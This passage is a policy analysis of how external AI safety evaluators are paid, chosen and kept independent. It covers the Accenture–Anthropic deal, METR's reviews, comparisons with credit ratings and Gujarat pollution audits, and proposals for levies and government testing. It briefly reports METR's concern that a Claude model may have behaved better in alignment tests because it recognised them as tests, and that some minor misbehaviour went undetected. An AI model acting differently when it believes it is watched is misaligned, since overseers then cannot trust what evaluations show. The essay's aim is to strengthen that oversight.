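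In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked that embedded evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and be confident that their funding would continue. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's own standard, AEF-1, can't stop the prospect of future access from shaping a current evaluation. AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation at a time, so it doesn't cover an evaluator's need to secure access for the next one.

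Evaluators who kept their distance from developers would feel less pressure but also learn less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees. Apollo stood to gain work from this argument, but METR, which charges nothing, also chose to work inside developers.

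### The Accenture agreement

Accenture's reasons to keep Anthropic happy go well beyond access. On 18 September 2026, the day the forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI company that Accenture agreed in January to buy, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment.

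Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, hence the total in Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, almost 15 times METR's income in 2024. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI budgeted, that would pay for about 430 people, far more than METR, Apollo and AISI's technical staff combined. However, the expected investment isn't a binding commitment, and money for "capacity" could go on training and software as well as evaluators' pay.

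Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It acknowledged in its announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from government or from a pooled fund, though neither source existed yet. A pooled fund would collect from many companies and pay evaluators through a separate body.

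The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment", according to LexisNexis, which also reported plans for joint products for finance, health care and the public sector. Anthropic is therefore paying Accenture to look for faults in a product that Accenture also uses and helps to sell.

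Accenture has some reason to be strict as a customer, because a Claude agent that leaked a client's data would embarrass Accenture too. But it also sells Claude to clients, which gives it a reason to be lenient in public. A report that Claude sometimes deceives its users would be awkward for a consultant recommending Claude to a bank. Accenture could serve both interests by telling Anthropic about a fault privately and describing it mildly in public. Anthropic could then fix the model, but nobody else would know how serious the fault had been.

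The arrangement conflicts with a condition in the forum's letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Some of the signatories run groups that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they could benefit from the condition. But it also reflects experience in accounting. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. The firm approved Enron accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling them many kinds of consulting.

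The best argument for Accenture's independence is its size. Even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture as fees, it would make up only about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion revenue. Accenture can therefore plausibly claim to meet the rule Anthropic published in October, that evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent. But Enron also provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the partners who managed its account stood to lose far more than the firm did if Enron left. The same could be true of the managers at Faculty who run the Anthropic work.

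Anthropic can also argue that it had no better option, since a pooled fund might take years to set up and METR's six people can't examine everything. Paying an evaluator openly and admitting the conflict of interest is better than hiding the conflict or having no evaluator. But five years is a long time for a temporary arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal, and a firm with hundreds of staff on such contracts would have good reason to oppose a change.

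### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's are the best-known example of the risk in letting a company pay for its own evaluation. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, they sold their ratings to investors, and then they began charging the borrowers instead.

Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors for bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap to compare the two agencies. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared once borrowers paid both agencies. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower quality, as one would expect if payment was the cause.

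Mortgage securities, which are investments backed by bundles of home loans, made the problem much worse. The agencies had thousands of customers for ordinary bond ratings, but a few investment banks arranged most of the mortgage deals. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top rating that year.

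Like the mortgage market, frontier AI has a few large customers and a product that outsiders struggle to understand without the seller's data. The customers also choose who evaluates them. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Developers don't have to hire the bodies that California designates under SB 813, so those bodies will also need to attract customers.

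The comparison with credit ratings is weaker in another respect. A top rating was worth money because financial rules made it easier for banks and pension funds to hold highly rated bonds. An AI company can usually release a model whatever its evaluator writes, so it has less reason to push for a favourable verdict than the banks selling those bonds did. That would change if a good report protected the company from lawsuits or was required before it could sell the model.

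Mistakes in safety evaluations may also take longer to come to light than mistakes in credit ratings. When borrowers stopped paying their mortgages, it became clear within a year or two that the ratings had been wrong. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model couldn't help someone make a biological weapon, nothing may happen for years, and many more models could pass under the same lenient methods in the meantime.

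Payment was one problem for the agencies, but their calculations also gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. It is still hard to say how much of the disaster came from wanting to please customers and how much from bad modelling. The two would be at least as hard to tell apart in AI evaluation, because its methods are so new.

### Job offers and investors

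An evaluator may hope to work for a developer even if their employer takes no money from it. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that someone could truthfully answer no while holding a job offer from the developer, or a week after leaving the company. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

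Bak-Coleman's first example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR answered no to the checklist question but disclosed elsewhere in the report that one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, so a reader who relied on that answer alone would have missed this. He also found that a researcher had moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on METR's May 2026 report on several developers, including OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and later helped write a Transluce report on tests of an OpenAI model.

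He doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding. But adding a question about recent jobs and current offers would take almost no effort, and METR's disclosure suggests that careful evaluators would be willing to answer it.

An assessor can also have a conflict of interest because a developer's rival has invested in it. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't automatically rule Goodfire out. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their guidelines, under which an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Anthropic's investment could damage trust even if it had no effect on Goodfire's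 work, because OpenAI could dismiss a harsh report as a rival's attack.

### Shared friends and assumptions

Evaluators and developers also share many friends, donors and former colleagues. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the forum's 12 member organisations. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that support evaluation groups, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at the charity Longview Philanthropy.

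Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks many would, and asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their billionaire investors also funded the groups that inspected them.

His map shows who is connected to whom, but not how much those connections matter. In a field this small, nearly all experienced people will have worked with one another. Some of the donors and evaluators he includes may also have become involved because they distrust AI companies. Still, even honest, well-informed people can make the same mistakes as their friends.

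This danger is greatest in an evaluator monoculture, where most evaluators learned the same methods from the same people. Suppose three evaluators each miss a particular fault 20% of the time. All three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%) if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they search in the same way and miss the same cases. A developer that hired all three could then advertise three independent assessments while getting little more protection than from one.

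Evaluators in a monoculture may also share a view of which harms deserve attention. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. An evaluator who agrees with a developer that the main danger is models escaping human control may never ask how those models affect lonely teenagers, even if the developer would have allowed the question.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of harm and "do more to protect AI companies than people". One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

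As a partial remedy, the forum asks in its letter that developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to publish any disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. This would help only if the organisations really differed. Four groups whose leaders had trained together might disagree about details but all fail to examine the same risk.

### Free computing and control of the tests

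Chan and Huamani report that METR uses the free model access it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The theft of METR's credits showed that this access can be worth large sums. If a developer stopped supplying credits, METR could still read documents and interview staff, but it would have to cut back its testing or ask donors for more money.

Adan and colleagues have studied this kind of dependence in African evaluation projects. They started with more than 200 possible sources from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and how (design authority) and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority).

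Three researchers independently coded every project from public documents, using shared definitions, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period. They counted free credits from a technology company as partial control at best. By these rules, METR controls its donations but only partly controls its free computing.

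| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one, not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| African researchers | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African researchers | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African researchers | African researchers | 2 | High |
| African researchers | None used | 2 | Limited to critique or analysis |

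Of the twelve projects, only the two in which African researchers controlled both the design and the infrastructure reached high independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion, so the individual cases are more informative than the overall pattern.

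The African research community Masakhane designed a test called Uhura and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uhura relied on free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Another project, IrokoBench, had to combine computing from five short-term sources. Neither project documented a way to keep testing new models after it ended.

Independence doesn't always require much money, though. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the two projects with high independence, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for its main study and paid for it with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but none designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of equipment can't have kept the hospitals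 out.

To find out whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues looked at three tests that the international network of AI safety institutes ran jointly in 2024 and 2025. They coded the role of all ten member institutes in each test, giving 29 records because the United States missed the third. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model in any of the tests, so poverty doesn't fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether either country wanted a larger role.

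The division of work may have affected quality. In the third exercise, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya's staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the grading tools. The study can't show that the division of work caused the errors.

These cases show that an evaluator can write good questions and get credit as an author without being able to check the answers. Embedded evaluators at frontier developers face a similar risk, since they may be unable to rerun a test once their access ends with the project. The cases provide little evidence about whether developers influence findings, because the outsiders in control were often governments or universities.

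### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR depends on Anthropic for access and free computing, but it publicly criticised the company twice in the spring of 2026. In March, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, "but not negligible", and thought several steps of the argument were weak.

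METR's main objection was that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out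 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated research in an important field.

Anthropic kept working with METR. It was preparing to revise both reports when METR published its reviews, and in October it gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. These events are evidence that an evaluator doesn't have to flatter a developer to be invited back. They also suggest that Anthropic saw some benefit in letting a critic speak.

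But METR is an unusual evaluator. It takes no fees, has plenty of donors and depends on its reputation for independence, so it had something to gain from being strict. Its reviews are weak evidence of what a firm would do if Anthropic paid it for reviews and the two also bought other services from each other.

METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk both times, and did so again in November despite its doubts about the early warning threshold.

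An evaluator might agree because the models really are low-risk, or because it feels free to criticise an argument but not to call a model dangerous. Suppose a completely independent evaluator would reject one in ten conclusions that a model is low-risk. It would still have a 73% chance of accepting three in a row (0.9³), so three agreements do little to distinguish it from an evaluator that would never reject any.

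Selection makes the record of external reviews harder to interpret. Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer, and companies that expect harsh criticism may never ask for a review. Other evaluators may have decided not to apply, asked for access and been refused, or dropped a question before anyone wrote it down. Developers could reveal some of this by naming every evaluator they approached, turned down or stopped inviting, and giving their reasons.

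## Which ways of paying and choosing evaluators would make them less dependent?

Under the developer-pays model, the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, chooses it, sets the scope of the work and can end the work by cancelling the contract or not renewing it. An evaluator can be free of one of these pressures and still be subject to the others. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic invited METR in and was able to withdraw part of its autumn assessment.

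Each decision gives the company a different kind of influence. If it pays the evaluator, it can make the evaluator lose money for a harsh report. If it chooses the evaluator, it can get lenient reports from honest people by picking those who already share its views. If it sets the scope, it can keep a strict evaluator from examining a weakness. If it can end the work, it can stop an investigation that is going badly for the company.

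The main alternatives move different decisions away from the developer:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays contract | Developer | Developer | Developer and evaluator, by negotiation | Developer |
| Donations | Donors | Developer, by invitation | Developer and evaluator, by negotiation | Developer, by withdrawing access, or donors |
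| Review ordered by a regulator | Developer | Regulator, or developer with its approval | Regulator | Regulator |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers together | Fund | Fund and evaluator | Fund, or a developer that leaves |
| Compulsory levy | Developers together | Fund | Fund and evaluator | Fund |
| Government testing, voluntary for developers | Taxpayers | Government | Government and developer, by negotiation | Either side |
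| Government testing required by law | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Government |

A law that makes audits compulsory doesn't necessarily take any of these decisions away from developers. Illinois's law requires audits by competent auditors who are "financially independent" of developers, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, it doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. A developer there can still replace an auditor it dislikes.

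### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the company being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

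The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

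The trial randomly put 233 of its 473 plants under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

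The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules and found that auditors there had often made up their numbers. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

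Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

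Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. The back-checkers might also have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years. Because the researchers raised the money themselves, the trial doesn't show whether companies would accept a compulsory fee.

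### Six clients and few evaluators

No one has shown that AI evaluators invent results, so there is no reason to expect an 80% improvement from applying the same rules to them. But the trial shows that certificates and limits on repeat work can fail badly when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

Central payment should be easy to adapt to AI, since a fund can pay evaluators for six developers as well as for hundreds of factories. Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators are scarce and specialised, whereas the Gujarat scheme had more willing auditors than it had work for. Suppose ten groups are qualified in general, but only five can test for biological weapons, and of those five, one has a conflict of interest and two are busy. The fund would be choosing at random between two groups. That is still better than letting the developer choose, but it requires some spare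 capacity, because if one more group were unavailable, only one would be left.

Frequent reassignment would also waste time. An evaluator needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, and Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading companies at about two months. If assigning an evaluator took six weeks, the work would start when the next model was nearly ready. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly. For AI, a fund could assign a team to one developer for two or three years and then move the team to another.

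Back-checks need redesigning for a field with few assessments. If checkers revisit 20% of jobs, a team that audits 15 factories a year has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of facing at least one check. A team that completes three four-month AI projects in that time has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). Repeating a fifth of the test runs in every assessment would be better than repeating one assessment in five. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model available, and the original evaluators would have to save their prompts and settings.

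A second team can rerun a test more easily than it can check a judgement. When an evaluator judges whether managers take safety seriously, the best available check may be to have someone else read the same interviews and documents.

The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. A pollution reading has a fairly clear right answer, but METR's three defensible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a back-checker, they would have reason to choose the most conventional method, even when they thought it was wrong. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A bonus could still work for narrow tasks with known answers, such as spotting cheating planted in a set of transcripts.

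Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. No American agency has comparable power over a frontier developer that receives a bad safety evaluation. Changing who pays might therefore make reports more honest without making models safer, unless customers, insurers or lawmakers act on the reports.

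### What other industries do

Kalkar and colleagues describe several arrangements that AI evaluation might draw on. None of them takes all four decisions away from the audited company, and some weren't meant to.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The law requires listed companies and stockbrokers to pay fees that fund the PCAOB, and it can take legal action against those that don't. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB can inspect audits and punish bad ones, which gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients but doesn't remove that pressure. Its fee is a good model for collecting money from AI developers because they couldn't withhold it after a harsh report. Lawmakers would have to go further than they did for accounting if they also wanted to change who picks the evaluator.

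British financial regulation gives the regulator control over that choice without creating a fund. When the Financial Conduct Authority is worried about a bank or other firm, it can require a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The regulator either appoints the reviewer itself or has to approve the firm's choice, and the firm pays in both cases.

An AI regulator with this power could have ordered a review after the break-in at Hugging Face and decided what it covered. OpenAI would have paid but couldn't have narrowed the questions. The main weakness is that a regulator usually orders a review only after it has a reason to worry. Kalkar and colleagues note that lawmakers would need to define what justifies a review. If the threshold were too high, the review would come after the damage, and if it were too low, officials could use repeated reviews to punish a company they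 disliked.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, gets its money jointly from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor industry. Separate committees, independent of the sponsors and of each other, oversee the research and review the results. This helps keep carmakers and the government from shaping the findings.

Such an institute rarely has to judge a single sponsor, though. Evidence that exhaust fumes cause asthma affects every carmaker, while an evaluator who finds that a model deceives its users has a result that mainly affects the company that made it. The institute is therefore a better model for developing shared tests and funding studies of evaluation methods than for auditing a particular developer.

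Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust's company employs the board members, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Meta therefore can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by cancelling a payment or dismissing a member.

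Meta can still decide not to refill the trust. The board has little to fear from this while the trust holds six years of funding, but with six months left, it depends on Meta's goodwill almost as much as an ordinary contractor does. An AI developer that copied the trust could reduce this problem by promising to top it up every year so that it always held at least three years of funding. If the developer stopped paying, the evaluators would have time to find other funding, and the public would have a clear warning.

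### A clearinghouse for evaluations

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation that would provide accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. The federation, a nonprofit that studies science policy, published the proposal in September, the month the developers made their promises. A summary on the federation's page *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*, apparently referring to the same clearinghouse, says it would "neutrally mediate the assignment of auditors to audits".

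The federation justifies its proposal by saying that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. This is slightly overstated, since AISI chooses its own staff and methods when it tests models, but the claim is true of most private evaluation, including METR's unpaid work.

A single clearinghouse that handled accreditation, funding and assignments would already know which evaluators were competent, which had conflicts of interest and which were available, and a developer would deal with one office instead of several. The main objection is that the clearinghouse would have a great deal of power. An evaluator that offends one developer today can still work with the others, but offending the clearinghouse could put it out of business.

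Kalkar and colleagues would divide the power differently. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a detailed plan, including the questions they wanted to answer and the evidence they needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms would check the quality of the plans before comparing prices. Developers could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but they couldn't choose a replacement.

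This would also take away much of the developer's control over scope. The evaluator would propose what to examine, the oversight body would judge whether the evaluator's requests for information were reasonable, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

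Even so, developers might capture the administrator. Six large companies would watch every appointment far more closely than the public would. The administrator's staff would probably come from the same small circle as the evaluators and developers, and might hope to return to it. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance, having a public body approve its budget, and publishing an independent audit of its accounts each year. The audit would catch theft but might miss a pattern of giving the hardest cases to the most lenient evaluators. Publishing every assignment and the names of the groups that weren't chosen would make that pattern easier to spot.

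A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that an independent nonprofit run the fund, partly because competitors who share costs directly might break competition law. The AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants, initially worked this way, run by the Meridian Institute. But a developer could leave the fund after a bad report or refuse access to the evaluator it had chosen. The companies' contract with the fund would therefore need to guarantee evaluators access and require long notice before a company leaves.

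A compulsory fund would take longer because Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would then have to write rules, appoint an administrator and calculate fees. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. The Accord's signatories will have hired their own auditors long before such a fund could assign any.

### What a levy might cost

Suppose a levy pays for the 72 evaluators in the earlier estimate. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person, but AVERI doesn't test models. Evaluators who do would also need computing power and secure premises, so $700,000 per person is a reasonable assumption for the total cost.

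*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes that government-funded research centres test models. After the first year, this would cost $20 million to $50 million a year for 38 to 58 people, or very roughly $530,000 to $860,000 each. The memo describes its staffing figures as hypothetical, so they support the assumption only loosely.

The fund would also need about 20% more for back-checks and then 10% for administration:

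72 × $700,000 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ $66.5 million a year.

If the six signatories shared this equally, each would pay about $11.1 million. The result depends mainly on how many people the fund employs and what they cost:

| Evaluators, before back-checks | Cost per person | Total levy per year | Equal share for each of six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | $700,000 | $33.3 million | $5.5 million |
| 72 | $500,000 | $47.5 million | $7.9 million |
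| 72 | $700,000 | $66.5 million | $11.1 million |
| 72 | $1,000,000 | $95.0 million | $15.8 million |
| 144 | $700,000 | $133.1 million | $22.2 million |

Equal shares would be simple but hard on smaller developers, and might keep new ones out of the market. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a sliding scale, like the one clothing brands use to pay for safety inspections of textile factories. For example, developers could share half the levy equally and the other half in proportion to the computing power they use for training. A developer with 35% of the six companies' combined computing power would pay about $17.2 million, and one with 5% would pay about $7.2 million. The administrator would need to see computing figures that developers treat as secret, and someone would have to check them.

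The largest developer would then provide about a quarter of the money. If the fund were voluntary and that developer left, the fund would lose the money for about 19 of its 72 evaluators, unless the others made up the difference. The threat of leaving could influence the administrator even if nobody stated it. This is the best reason to make the levy compulsory, since a large developer could pay any of these sums without difficulty.

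Developers could also spend far more outside the fund. Anthropic's expected spending under its Accenture agreement alone averages about three times the whole levy. An evaluator might judge a developer leniently during an assignment from the fund in the hope of winning a bigger contract like this. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. The ban would also need to cover private evaluation contracts and last for some time after each assignment.

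A fund can collect money faster than it can find competent evaluators. The full plan needs 72 evaluators and about 14 more for back-checks. If the fund found only 36 in its first year, it would spend about $27.7 million on them and their administration, leaving $38.8 million unspent. An administrator under pressure to show results might hire people who weren't ready, or offer higher pay to people who already do the work at METR or AISI.

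A safer levy would be based on the number of posts the fund has filled, plus a fixed amount for training. A hundred placements at the price of METR's internship would cost about $9.6 million, a quarter of the unspent money. The number of experienced people who could supervise them would then limit the number of placements. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for training and new entrants, and would have the law specify in advance what happens to unused money. Carrying that money over to the next year would be better than refunding it, because refunds would give developers a reason to keep posts empty.

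### Donors

Philanthropists can pay evaluators without a new law, and METR has shown that a group with generous donors can criticise a developer and be invited back. Donations also suit work that a fund or customer might not order, such as checking whether a standard test still measures anything useful.

But donors can't require a developer to give evaluators access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, which argues for both philanthropic and government funding, points out that developers often deny full access to groups that have no relationship with them. Even when donors pay instead of the developer, the developer can therefore still choose the evaluator and stop the work.

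Donors also have preferences. Bak-Coleman argues that many evaluation groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has spent heavily on reducing the risk of human extinction. Donors influence which questions evaluators have time to study, even if they never try to change a finding. An evaluator might struggle to fund research on a less fashionable harm even if every developer offered access.

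An endowment would make a group less dependent on donors' continued approval. Covering METR's 2024 spending of $8.2 million would take an endowment of about $205 million, assuming it paid out 4% a year. That is a lot to commit to one organisation whose methods may be out of date in five years. Grants of three to five years from several unconnected donors would be a more realistic way to protect evaluators' independence.

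### Testing by governments

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and with the right law they wouldn't need its permission either. They would depend on politicians instead, as events at CAISI in 2026 show. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

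Those assessments stayed about as hidden from the public as they would have if a developer had the right to redact them. An administration might also press CAISI to suppress a worrying result because it wanted rapid progress, or to publicise a minor fault because it disliked a particular company.

Secrecy makes such interference hard to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the government for not explaining how it tests frontier models. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little.

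CAISI also lacks money. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that its $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs. The lower figure is almost the same as the levy in the example, so developers' fees could cover it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. A fee-funded CAISI would depend less on Congress for its budget, but the president's officials could still dismiss its director.

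IAPS, a policy research group, also wants CAISI exempted from releasing sensitive commercial information under freedom of information law. Developers would probably share more if they could count on this exemption, but outsiders like Protect Democracy would find it harder to learn how CAISI tests models.

The federation's memo on research centres proposes partly separating the testers from the officials who decide. Under a 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to write classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, and its director also decides which models count as dangerous enough for special treatment. Under the proposal, centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government and have staff with security clearance, would take over the testing. They would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year and report to the NSA director,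 who would still make the final decision.

These centres don't rely on developers for income, but they rely on the Defense Department, which would assign the work. Their reports would be classified, so the public would have to trust both the testers and the officials who read them. Since developers take part voluntarily, a company could refuse to submit a model. The memo warns that some may refuse because they can't see what the tests cover or whether the government treats every company alike.

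Governments could limit political interference by giving the head of a testing body a fixed term and requiring the body to publish a summary of every assessment by a set date. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that oversees evaluators could be outside government, where government limits on pay would not apply. Separate sources of money would also help. If a levy, several donors and a government each paid for some evaluators, a developer or politician who wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence more than one of them. This would duplicate work, which is hard to justify while evaluators are so scarce, except when testing for the most dangerous abilities.

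### What developers could give up now

Developers could hand over some of the four decisions without waiting for a law. Many of the auditors' contracts due by the end of December can probably still be changed.

The easiest decision for a developer to give up is whether to end the work early. It could sign a two-year contract and put the whole fee into a trust at the start. For a team of six at $700,000 per person per year, the fee would be $8.4 million. The developer could recover the money only if an independent arbitrator found that the evaluator had broken the contract, for example by leaking secrets.

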